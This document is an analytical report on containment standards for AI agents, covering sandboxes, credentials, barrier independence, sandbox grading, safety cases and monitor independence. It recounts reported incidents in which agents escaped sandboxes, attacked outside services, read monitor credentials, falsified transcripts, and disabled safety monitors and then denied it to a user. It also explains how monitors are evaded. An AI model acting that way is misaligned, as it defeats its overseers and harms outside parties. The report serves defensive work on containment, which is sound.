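Practice 1 does not mention package stores or caches (stored copies of data that many machines can use). Its closest item is to map and restrict unauthorised communication across internal and external systems. A standard should be more explicit, given what happened at OpenAI. Following Lampson's rule of transitivity, if an agent can write to a service or make it fetch something, the service is part of the boundary and needs the same limits as the agent.

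For a package store, a containment standard could require that agents have read-only access and that separate groups of agents not share a login. A separate process that no agent can control would download approved packages in advance, so the store would not need internet access. OpenAI's repair in early July included only one of these measures, removing the shared login.

A store stocked in advance will sometimes lack a package that a task requires. This is also a safety problem, because OpenAI's agents first looked for a way out in May when they could not get files they needed. Operators should therefore check that agents can complete each task within its boundary.

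### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. No attacker or sandbox escape was involved. A credential without the right to delete would have prevented the loss, and a separate credential for the backups would have limited it.

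A TechRadar article recommends giving every agent its own credential, limited in scope, short-lived and revocable. An operator can then cut off a single agent and trace each action to the agent that took it, which is hard to do when many agents share a login. Revocation matters because switching off one machine may not stop an agent that still has access to other services. Participants at a NIST workshop in May raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

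Short credential lifetimes mainly make stolen credentials less useful. They do little to stop an agent that causes damage within minutes, and they do not cover other people's credentials, such as the 14 that an agent found exposed on the internet.

### Persistence, model weights and unmonitored inference

A persistence mechanism is anything that lets an activity continue or resume after the operator believes it has ended. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the example of code planted to reopen access later. The unauthorised account OpenAI found in its package store on 5 July could have served this purpose, as could the base its agents set up on Modal.

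The agencies single out two channels, copying a model's weights and unmonitored inference. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Unmonitored inference means running a model where the operator does not record what it does. Either could make the other requirements irrelevant, because limits on a sandbox do not apply to a copy of the model somewhere else. None of the incidents described above involved copied weights, so this requirement is a precaution against a severe failure, whereas most of the others respond to events that have happened.

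During training, the model itself can carry behaviour forward, as OpenAI's research model probably did, and a fresh sandbox does nothing about that.

### Barriers that do not all fail together

Several barriers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three barriers fails in one run in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million. But if one administrator password opens all three, and agents obtain it in one run in a thousand, the combined risk is about one in a thousand. A fourth barrier behind the same password would not reduce it. Even this calculation understates the risk, because agents can search for the shared weakness and tell one another when they find it.

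At OpenAI, the package store offered a way around both the sandbox and the network controls. A standard could require that no single password, administrator account or shared service can open two barriers, and that at least one barrier runs on different software from the others.

Keeping agents in separate compartments also gives an operator a better chance of stopping only the affected ones during an incident. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and uses containment as a criterion for evaluating AI systems. It warns that operators who don't grasp the extent of an incident could suspend the whole system unnecessarily.

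### Readiness before a run

Practice 2 covers the people and decisions around these controls. Operators should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. They should also work with independent auditors and carry out a structured risk assessment before training, evaluation or deployment. According to National Law Review, operators should start or resume these activities only when leadership is satisfied with the risk.

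OpenAI's staff correctly identified the activity on 27 June but let the run continue. Clear criteria might have changed that decision, especially together with item 1.6, which calls for automated enforcement and a policy that sets the response to defined scenarios. If contact between supposedly separate agents automatically stops a run, the on-call staff do not have to judge how serious the contact is.

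Approval by leaders is a weaker safeguard, because leaders can sincerely judge the risk acceptable when no one has told them about a problem. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to learn of the relevant risks before deciding on pauses and restarts, but executives would still depend on staff to report those risks. One assessment can cover several runs. This is reasonable for a developer that starts thousands of agents, as long as a new model or wider permissions trigger a new assessment.

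OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their first assignments concern alignment, monitoring and the analysis of models during training. None specifically tests the sandbox or network boundary, which failed in July.

### Prescribed controls or required outcomes

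A standard can prescribe a control or require the result that the control is supposed to produce. The wording below is illustrative.

| Subject | Prescribed control | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network | All outbound traffic passes through a gateway with an allowlist | No agent can exchange data with an unlisted address by any route |
| Environment | The operator destroys each machine after one run | Nothing from one run is available to another unless the operator has listed it |
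| Credentials | Each agent has its own credential, which expires within an hour | A stolen credential gives no access beyond the task or after it ends |
| Weights | No agent account has permission to read the weight files | No agent can copy the weights or run the model unobserved |

With prescribed controls, a small contractor knows what to do and an inspector knows what to look for. A simple rule that the sandbox has no unlisted connection, checked before each run, would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. But prescriptions become outdated, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details. Operators can also meet them and still be insecure, because a gateway and an allowlist are of little use if a listed service can fetch anything from the internet.

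OpenAI would have breached the network outcome in the table on 8 July, whichever flaw the agents had used. But given Lampson's doubts about identifying every channel, nobody can prove in advance that a system will meet such an outcome. A developer could therefore believe that it complied until its agents got out.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has chosen a looser approach. In November 2026 it published a framework for examining banks' use of AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the framework calls for more controls as the potential consequences of a use increase, and it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. This can work where examiners already know the bank and can ask further questions, but a containment standard cannot assume that every AI developer has such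 an examiner.

The stronger design combines a binding outcome with a short list of prescribed controls that every operator must implement as a minimum. The standard should replace "where possible" with a requirement to record each exception in writing, including who approved it, the reason and the substitute control. Otherwise, operators can skip the allowlist just because it is inconvenient.

### Useful tools and realistic tests

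Every tool makes an agent more useful and gives it another way to cause harm. The trade-off is less severe if the operator separates actions that are easy to undo from those that are not. The export-button agent can edit a copy of the code freely, because the operator can throw the copy away. Publishing a package, deleting a database and making a payment are harder to reverse, so the agent can prepare a request for a person or a simple program to approve. Approval takes time, but such actions should be a small part of most jobs. Writing a separate boundary for each of 30,000 agents would be impractical, so a large developer would need standard boundaries for common types of task.

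Tests pose a harder problem because an evaluator may want to know whether an agent would attack outside systems, and a sealed sandbox gives it no access to any. The seal interferes little with measuring ability, because the evaluator can put a copy of the target inside. It is more difficult to find out what the agent would choose to do, because its choice may depend on whether it thinks the target is real, as Anthropic's cases at Irregular suggest.

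An evaluator can build imitation websites and services inside the sealed environment and see whether the agent attacks them. A capable model may notice the imitation, in which case the result shows only how it behaves when it suspects a test. This limits what the evaluator learns, but opening the connection could harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. The agencies similarly want operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, but to use AI systems only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

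An agent that mistakes the real internet for a simulation may attack real organisations, as happened at Irregular. The opposite mistake is safer, because an attack on an imitation of the internet damages only the imitation. Evaluators who want realism should therefore make a sealed environment look open and never describe an open one as sealed.

### The same rules at every stage?

NIST and its partners wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added that the practices may also apply to deployers. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA focuses more narrowly on agents before deployment, particularly those with reduced safeguards.

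In the spring of 2026, agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had already issued guidance for deployers in critical infrastructure and defence, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, lists the guidance's five categories of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The guidance covers agents from design to operation and addresses third-party components separately, which fits the lesson of the package store. The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change.

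The two documents differ in emphasis largely because they are written for different readers. A hospital can give an agent a minor task, observe it for a month and then extend its permissions. A developer testing a new model with its filters off has no such experience to rely on, so it needs strict isolation from the first run.

All seven requirements make sense at every stage, but how strict they are should depend on which safeguards the model has and what it can reach. Training and evaluation can usually do without a live internet connection, so a near-total block is practical there. Training also needs a check on whether rewards are teaching the model to get around its limits. A publicly deployed agent often needs the web and its customer's accounts, which makes narrow credentials and approval of irreversible actions more important than a short allowlist. Such an agent also reads more material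 from strangers, so prompt injection is a larger part of the risk.

Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook. A developer's own coding agents may work close to the model weights, the training code and the company's secrets, and may run for long periods on unreleased models. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers internal use, but their description of the intended audience includes it only if the developer counts as a deployer of its own agents. A standard should name internal use explicitly and apply the limits on weights and unmonitored inference most strictly there.

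## How could containment be graded and tested?

Operators can call their agents "sandboxed" whether they meet all the requirements above or hardly any. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives examples of how engineering teams use the word. One team runs the agent in a container, which separates programs but lets them share the host machine's operating system. Another uses a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. A third only makes some files read-only. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) add that AI researchers also apply the term to simulators and supervised trials. A regulator who reads that a model "ran in a sandbox" therefore can't tell whether it could have reached the internet.

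### Seven layers and five strengths

The taxonomy is an attempt at a common scale. Its author, who writes as georgebuilds, has scored 26 products so far and labels the work version 1.0, pending community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and compares it with several better-known frameworks, none of which scores the separate parts of a single agent sandbox.

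The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, from compute isolation, which separates the agent from the host machine, up to audit, which records what the agent did. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The full scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines strength by how a restriction takes effect. Each layer also gets a granularity score from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can set the control. For example, switching the network off completely is very strong but coarse.

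| Strength | Meaning | Example for network access |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing restricts the agent | An open internet connection |
| 1, cooperative | The agent's programs can ignore the restriction | Settings that ask programs to use a filtering gateway |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate program enforces it, and the operator can change it at any time | A gateway that all traffic has to pass through |
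| 3, kernel-enforced | The core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A system filter that refuses unlisted addresses |
| 4, structural | The route or resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

The step from a score of 1 to 2 matters most for agents that look for ways to escape. An elaborate filter still scores 1 if the agent's programs can bypass it.

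### Scoring one sandbox

Suppose a company builds the following sandbox for its export-button agent. The sandbox is invented, but the scores follow the guide's reference tables.

| Layer | What the company has built | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | A microVM for each job | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Fixed processor, memory and disk for each machine | 4 |
| 3. Files | A separate disk that holds only a copy of the source code | 4 |
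| 4. Network | Settings that ask programs to use a filtering gateway | 1 |
| 5. Credentials | An outside service adds the code-store password, which the agent never sees | 4 |
| 6. Actions | A rule checker that refuses changes to other repositories | 2 |
| 7. Audit | A full record of network traffic and system activity | 3 |

The agent can send the source code anywhere, even though the sandbox's scores add up to 22 and average about 3.1, which suggests kernel-enforced limits throughout. A second sandbox that scores 3 in the first five layers and 2 in the last two has a lower average, about 2.7, but its network filter would stop the transfer. Ranking the two sandboxes by their lowest scores, 1 and 2, therefore puts them in the right order, while ranking them by average does not.

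Averaging is also mathematically flawed because it treats the steps between scores as equal. The scores are only ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Averaging also lets a high score for the virtual machine offset a low score for a network limit that the agent can ignore. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup has this imbalance, with a strong virtual machine but an open network and passwords that the agent can read.

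Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, turn the minimum into a formal rule. They grade evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and avoid numbers because numbers would imply more precision than the evidence supports. For a claim D, they collect everything whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, a set they call Rel(D), and give each item d in it a grade e(d). The claim's grade is then

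L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

A claim with no supporting evidence gets the grade "absent". In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an agent completes tasks in a test suite with imitation accounts. Even excellent records of the test contain no evidence about containment in real accounts, so the claim that the agent can safely use real accounts gets the grade "absent". The narrower claim that the agent completed the tasks with the tools it had in the test can still be supported.

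Tying the grade to a claim also fixes a problem with taking the minimum over all seven layers. If the company's sandbox had no memory limit, a runaway test could crash the host machine, and the minimum would fall to 0, the same as for a sandbox with an open internet connection. Yet the memory limit does not affect whether source code can leave. However, an operator who chooses which layers count could leave out one that scored badly. Singh and colleagues therefore require each choice to be justified by the threat analysis, and do not accept a low grade as a reason to exclude a layer.

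The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* has similar rules for particular threats. A product counts as addressing data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. The company's sandbox scores 4, 1 and 4, so it is rated only "partial". Replacing the ignorable settings with a kernel filter would raise the network score to 3 and the overall minimum to 2. Better audit records would change neither result. Audit is a form of monitoring, and a missing log doesn't weaken the boundary, so a standard would do better to grade containment and monitoring separately.

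No product covers all the layers well, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. The combined score can be too high, because a second product's filter improves the network layer only if all of the agent's traffic passes through it, and the two products may depend on the same password. Raftari points out that controls that each look acceptable alone can still leave a path open in combination. For example, the package store at OpenAI connected an isolated sandbox to the internet. The minimum score does not reveal such a path either, because each layer is scored separately.

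TechRadar identifies two more gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its audit layer covers whether logs exist but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. Because of the second gap, the taxonomy would have missed much of the trouble in June, when the alert worked but OpenAI's response failed. The Coder executive also tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public disclosures but mostly could not, because they omitted the resource and file limits and didn't name an isolation mechanism.

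### Matching containment to the hazard or to the attacker

In addition to scores for a sandbox's strength, an operator needs to know how strong it has to be. Two graded systems for other risks set the required level of protection in different ways.

The US manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* sets out four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. The level depends mainly on how dangerous the microbe is, but also on the planned work, since procedures that create a spray are riskier. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and staff can work with them on an open bench. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 3 laboratories add two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows only inwards. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear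 sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against theft of a model's weights, based on the attacker's capability. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and about $1,000. Level 3 should stop roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. Level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with around 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. As TechRadar notes, these levels do not rate whether a sandbox can contain an agent, but their logic may still apply.

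A laboratory can classify a microbe and build accordingly because the microbe's ability to get through an air filter changes little from month to month. An AI agent can examine its boundary, try several ways through and pass on what it learns, and its successor may do all of this better. Because the agent being contained is also the attacker, the better starting point is RAND's approach of naming the most capable attacker that the boundary should withstand and raising the requirement when models improve.

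RAND's categories would need changes, though. Most of them describe attackers who begin outside the organisation, whereas an agent begins inside the sandbox with permission to run code. People, months and dollars are also poor units for measuring software that an operator can copy thousands of times. A standard could instead specify the model's results on hacking tasks with its filters off, the number of agents and the computing budget for each task. The budget should be included because one agent with an unusually large budget did much of the organising at OpenAI.

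The hazard still matters, because the same model can do more damage on a machine that holds hospital records than on an empty one. A workable standard could base the minimum strength of each layer on the model's capability, and base the number of independent barriers and the amount of evidence required on the possible harm. The export-button agent might then need a 2 in every relevant layer if it ran on a modest model. OpenAI's research model might need a 4 for the network, which in practice means no connection.

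This creates a circular problem for new models, because the operator has to choose a sandbox before testing the model but needs the test to learn how capable it is. A laboratory with an unidentified sample can start with stricter precautions and relax them once it identifies the sample. A developer can do the same by assuming that a new model is clearly more capable than its predecessor until tests show otherwise.

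### Showing that a sandbox meets its grade

The easiest evidence to collect comes from a configuration check. The taxonomy comes with a small program that an operator runs inside the sandbox. The program tests whether it can open protected files, without writing to them, and whether it can contact well-known public addresses. It then produces a score for each layer.

The program runs inside the sandbox, so its assessment is incomplete. It may fail to recognise some virtual machines and score them as no isolation at all. It cannot assess how well a sandbox protects passwords if the sandbox holds none. It also cannot detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, so a well-hidden monitor earns no credit in the audit layer. An agent could also find any monitor that the program could find, which is a reason to inspect monitoring from the operator's side.

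The scoring guide ranks hands-on testing as the strongest evidence, followed by source code, official documentation, and inference from blog posts or marketing. Scores of 3 and 4 should ideally be based on hands-on tests. According to TechRadar, nearly every product score in the taxonomy came from reading documentation, so the published table can help in choosing what to test but can't replace certification.

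Configuration checks detect known mistakes. Finding unknown ones requires red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack the boundary, as NIST and its partner agencies recommend. The model due to go into the sandbox is an obvious tester, because it is the attacker the boundary has to stop. But if its attack succeeds, the model will be outside that boundary, so the operator needs to test a copy of the boundary inside a second, stronger one that has no connection to real systems.

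The testers should get at least the time, tools and number of agents that the real run will have. An hour of probing by one agent is weak evidence about a week-long run with thousands. Operators should also test the parts that must work after a failure. *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026 by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. It also recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access.

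When testers find no flaws in a sandbox, the sandbox may be good or the testers may be poor. An operator can check the testers by planting weaknesses without telling them, a technique software engineers have used for decades. Suppose the operator plants ten, and the testers find eight of them along with four real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those four are about 80 per cent of all the real flaws, so roughly one remains. Real flaws are often harder to find, so this estimate is optimistic. If the testers find only two of the ten planted weaknesses and no real flaws, their result is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

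Test results also go out of date. A new model, a new tool, another address on the allowlist or an update to a shared service can each open a route that did not exist during the test. An operator can run the configuration check automatically after every change and repeat the attack after large ones. According to The Vanguard USA, the US practices also call for checks before agents restart after an incident. Raftari proposes also verifying the boundary while the agents are running, because a check beforehand can miss a connection that opens later. Nobody has yet tested the hypotheses in his framework.

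Organisations can also use regular testing to decide how much freedom agents get. ASD (2026) advises organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it paused some training for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check its safeguards. However, a smaller run may produce a less capable model, which would be a weaker test of the boundary.

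### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to explain why a system is safe enough, which test results alone do not do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace its use to safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training.

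For the export-button agent, the main claim might be that no run can expose customer data. Two supporting claims would be that the agent's machine has no route to the database and that the agent's account has no permission to open the database. A connection test before each run would support the first, and the permission records and a failed trial login would support the second. The case would also have to include its assumptions, for example that the code store has no connection of its own to the database.

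Writing down assumptions is probably the most useful part of a safety case. OpenAI assumed that its package store would only deliver packages. A safety case would have required evidence for that assumption, and a reviewer could have asked what would happen if an agent took control of the store. The reviewer could then have graded the answer using Singh and colleagues' rule that a case can be no stronger than the weakest claim it needs.

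The main objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A developer that has spent months preparing a training run could make the same mistake. The remedy is a reviewer with enough time to examine the case and the authority to reject it.

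Training adds a further difficulty because the model changes during the run. A case written on the first day has to cover abilities the model does not have yet. It could state the level of capability up to which its argument holds, and require the developer to measure the model at intervals and stop training when it reaches that level.

### What a passed test leaves open

Anderson's 1972 warning that a failed break-in leaves a system's security unknown still applies, particularly to large populations of agents. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent per run (three divided by the number of runs) at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a population the size of Anthropic's 30,000 agents, that rate would allow about 90 escapes. To bring the figure below one, the operator would need some 90,000 clean runs. Even that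 many would be enough only if the agents do not help one another and the tests resemble the real work.

The second assumption often fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. The new evaluations will detect those failures if they recur, but OpenAI could build them only after seeing the failures in use.

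Strength scores also depend on what people already know. TechRadar's author thought OpenAI's network boundary looked like a 2. Under the scoring guide, a control with a known bypass scores 1. The same package store could therefore get a 2 from an inspector who did not know about its flaws and a 1 from one who did.

Testing a sandbox with current models cannot show that it will hold against a more capable one, which may find a flaw that every earlier tester missed. A sandbox's certificate should therefore state which model attacked it, how many agents were used, their computing budget and the date, and it should lapse when the operator runs a stronger model in the sandbox.

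## How does out-of-band monitoring differ from in-system monitoring?

A sandbox can pass every test and still fail, so an operator also needs monitors that detect when agents get past it and that the agents have not weakened. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened monitors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* dates the cases to 3 and 6 October.

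In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace messaging service, without posting anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent at first concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, but then had a subagent, an agent working under its direction, suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another. A different agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor, but the finished version had no monitor. When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it denied doing so.

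Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. They could weaken the monitoring because it was part of the software they were able to change.

### Three kinds of independence

How independent a monitor is depends on the answers to three separate questions:

- Can the agent reach the sensor? The sensor's settings, its stored records and the channel that carries its alerts all count.
- Does the agent write the evidence, as it does in a transcript?
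- Do the same people run both the agent and the monitor? If so, a team that wants a run to finish can ignore an alert or switch the monitor off.

A monitoring system can do well on one question and badly on another.

| Arrangement | Can the agent reach it? | Does the agent write the evidence? | Do the same people run both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of processor load, stored in the sandbox | Yes | No | Yes |
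| A second model on a separate server that reads the agent's chain of thought | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's traffic recorder at the network gateway | No | No | Yes |
| An outside auditor who reads transcripts stored in the sandbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another company's log of files arriving on its servers | No | Only the files' names and contents | No |

The second model, a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought, is the arrangement most likely to mislead a buyer or an inspector. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitor is separate software on a separate machine, and the agent may be unable to tamper with it. But the monitor can't detect the agent's real plan if the agent leaves it out of the text, so this counts as in-system monitoring however well the operator protects the server.

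Monitoring is out-of-band only if the answer to both of the first two questions is no. The third question is about organisations. A developer can run good out-of-band monitoring of its own agents, but outsiders then have to trust what it does with the results.

In OpenAI's first October case, the sensor kept working, which shows why reach has to include the alert channel. Reach can also change during a run, so a monitor that is out of band at the start may not be a few hours later. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool before responders stopped them.

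Agents can also start programs that nobody is monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since specifically instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to shut down workloads that do not meet this requirement.

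The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so more specific instructions may not be enough, because it would still have to recognise each attempt. A launch system that uses an account no agent holds can attach a monitor to every new workload, whether or not anyone recognises an attempt.

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to avoid it. To find out, the company plans to compare paired tests, rerun agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. The answer matters much more for training than for the design of the monitor, which has to stay on in either case.

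### View against isolation

Designers of intrusion detectors, which watch computers for signs of a break-in, faced the same problem decades ago. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, distinguish two ways of defeating a detector. An intruder can attack it, by tampering with the detector or something it relies on, or evade it, by disguising activity so the detector doesn't recognise it.

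Moving a detector out of the computer it monitors, the "host", makes it harder to attack but easier to evade. A detector inside the host has access to its programs, files and memory, which makes it difficult for an intruder to disguise their activity. But anyone who takes over the host can blind the detector or make it report false data. A detector on the network keeps working after a takeover, but it has to infer what is happening inside the host from the traffic going in and out, which an intruder can shape to mislead it.

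Some designers tried to protect detectors inside the host by hiding them, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought intruders could easily overcome this. Others moved the detector into the operating system's kernel. This helped, but many operating systems let a privileged user change the kernel's memory, and kernels also have exploitable bugs.

Both kinds of detector also tend to "fail open", meaning that activity continues unobserved when the detector stops. If a detector inside the host crashes, the host usually keeps running. If traffic overwhelms a network detector, its operator may not want to block the connection, because many other machines share it. Overload is a realistic risk with agents, whose traffic brought down OpenAI's package store in July.

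### Watching from underneath

Garfinkel and Rosenblum's solution was to put the detector underneath the host. A virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that provides its simulated hardware. The hypervisor has three useful properties:

- Isolation: software in the virtual machine cannot alter the hypervisor or a detector in a separate virtual machine.
- Inspection: the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's entire memory, processor state and storage.
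- Interposition: the hypervisor can step in when the virtual machine attempts certain operations, such as changing a protected setting.

A prototype of virtual machine introspection, Livewire, detected real attacks with a set of simple rules. The method also makes it easy to avoid failing open, because the hypervisor can freeze the virtual machine while a crashed detector restarts. The hypervisor can save a complete copy of a compromised machine for investigators.

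The method relies on the hypervisor being hard to break into. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought this reasonable because some hypervisors had only about 30,000 lines of code and a much simpler job than an operating system. This brings them closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the mechanism completely. But each monitoring feature adds code and possible bugs, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum used the hypervisor's existing functions where they could.

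OpenAI's incident suggests that such a detector would have to run outside the agent's virtual machine. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine. It could then have reached a monitor running there, but one in the hypervisor underneath would still have been out of reach.

A person wants to know which program opened which file, but the hypervisor provides only blocks of memory, processor values and pieces of disk. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap. To interpret this data, the detector uses information about how the operating system arranges it. For example, it can find the operating system's list of running programs in memory and turn the bytes there into names.

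An intruder who controls the operating system can rearrange those structures to mislead the detector. Simpler checks, such as searching for known malicious code, still work. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat all information from the monitored machine as "tainted" because it could be false or even designed to damage the detector that reads it.

With AI agents there is a second gap, between knowing what happened and knowing whether it was allowed. Introspection might prove that a program opened the customer database, but nothing in the machine's memory shows whether the task called for it. Raftari describes this problem in hacking tests, where the same action may be authorised against a simulated target but not against a real one. A network route to the target does not show that the action is authorised. The monitor needs to compare the action with the operator's written boundary.

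Introspection also reveals less about an agent than about an ordinary program. When the model runs on another company's servers, the agent's own machine holds the text sent to and from the model, but not the model's computation.

### One file, six possible records

Suppose the export-button agent sends a file of customer records to an outside address. Six places might hold a record of the transfer, including the identity provider, the service that issues and checks logins for a company's systems.

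| Vantage point | What it records | What it misses | What the agent could have falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning about the file and the request to send it | Whether the transfer took place, and any reasons the model left out | All of the text |
| Harness | The requested action, its settings and the result | What a program does after the agent has started it | The description of the action, and the log if the agent can reach it |
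| Host | The program that opened the file and the connection | The purpose, and anything that happens on other machines | The local records, if the agent gains control of the host |
| Network gateway | The time, the destination and the amount of data | The content if encrypted, and traffic that takes another route | The appearance of the traffic, but not the gateway's own record |
| Identity provider | The credential used, the service and the time | Transfers that need no company login | The apparent user, if the agent has somebody else's credential |
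| Receiving system | The file's arrival, the account and the sending address | Why the agent sent the file and where it found it | The file's name and contents, but not its arrival |

Records kept near the model explain the most, but those kept further away are usually harder to falsify. Comparing them can reveal a problem that no single record shows. If the transcript shows an upload of a short test report but the gateway records 40 megabytes leaving the network, someone should investigate, even if nobody can read the traffic.

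The receiving system is easy to overlook because it may belong to someone else. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive says that a company using a vendor's agent may not have the agent's trajectory, because the vendor holds it. But the company has logs from its own identity provider, cloud services, code stores and data platforms. He recommends checking these logs for departures from each agent's normal behaviour and treating what the agent reports about itself as an unverified claim.

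The 2026 incidents support the advice. OpenAI's agents logged in to Hugging Face with credentials they had found. OpenAI's identity provider would not normally record logins to another company's service, but Hugging Face had the relevant records and detected the attack.

According to the same article, organisations typically keep these logs for 90 days, but Google took roughly four months to confirm its model's access to three companies in May. By then, the companies could have deleted the best evidence of what the model had done in their systems.

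### Encryption and permitted services

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a gateway can usually record where data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained. An operator can configure the gateway to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The gateway then handles passwords and private files in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. It still cannot read a file that the agent encrypted before sending.

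The alternative is to record the file on the host or in the harness before encryption. This gives a clearer view but less isolation, because the sensor is closer to the agent. Introspection is attractive here because it can read the data from the host's memory before encryption and needs no sensor inside the host.

Traffic to a permitted destination is even harder to judge. McCann gives the example of an agent that can query a database, send email and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information, but nobody checks the browsing tool, so the agent uses it to send data out. Each tool use is permitted on its own. If the website is on the allowlist, the allowlist would not block the transfer, and a traffic record would show only another visit to an approved site.

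OpenAI's package store had the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues report that agents could leave messages there with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that, as they understand it, the store's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep users' activity separate. At the network level, an agent exchanging messages through the store would have looked much like one fetching software.

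The store's own log was probably the best place to notice the difference. But agents gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June, and after that the operator could not assume its log was safe from tampering. A receiving system's log is independent of an agent only while the agent does not control that system. An operator can reduce the risk by immediately copying each entry to storage where the sending system can add records but not change or delete them. Entries written after a takeover may still be false, but the agent cannot revise the earlier ones.

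### What an agent's own records are worth

None of the outside records in the table can show what an agent was trying to achieve. Investigators worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by reading transcripts that included the models' raw chains of thought. With network records alone, they might have kept the theory about stolen answers.

The October cases also show how useful an agent's reasoning can be. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and had then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The Astra agent told its user that it had not removed the monitor, so the user would have learned more from a record of its reasoning than from its answer.

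But agents also tampered with their records during the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small-scale.

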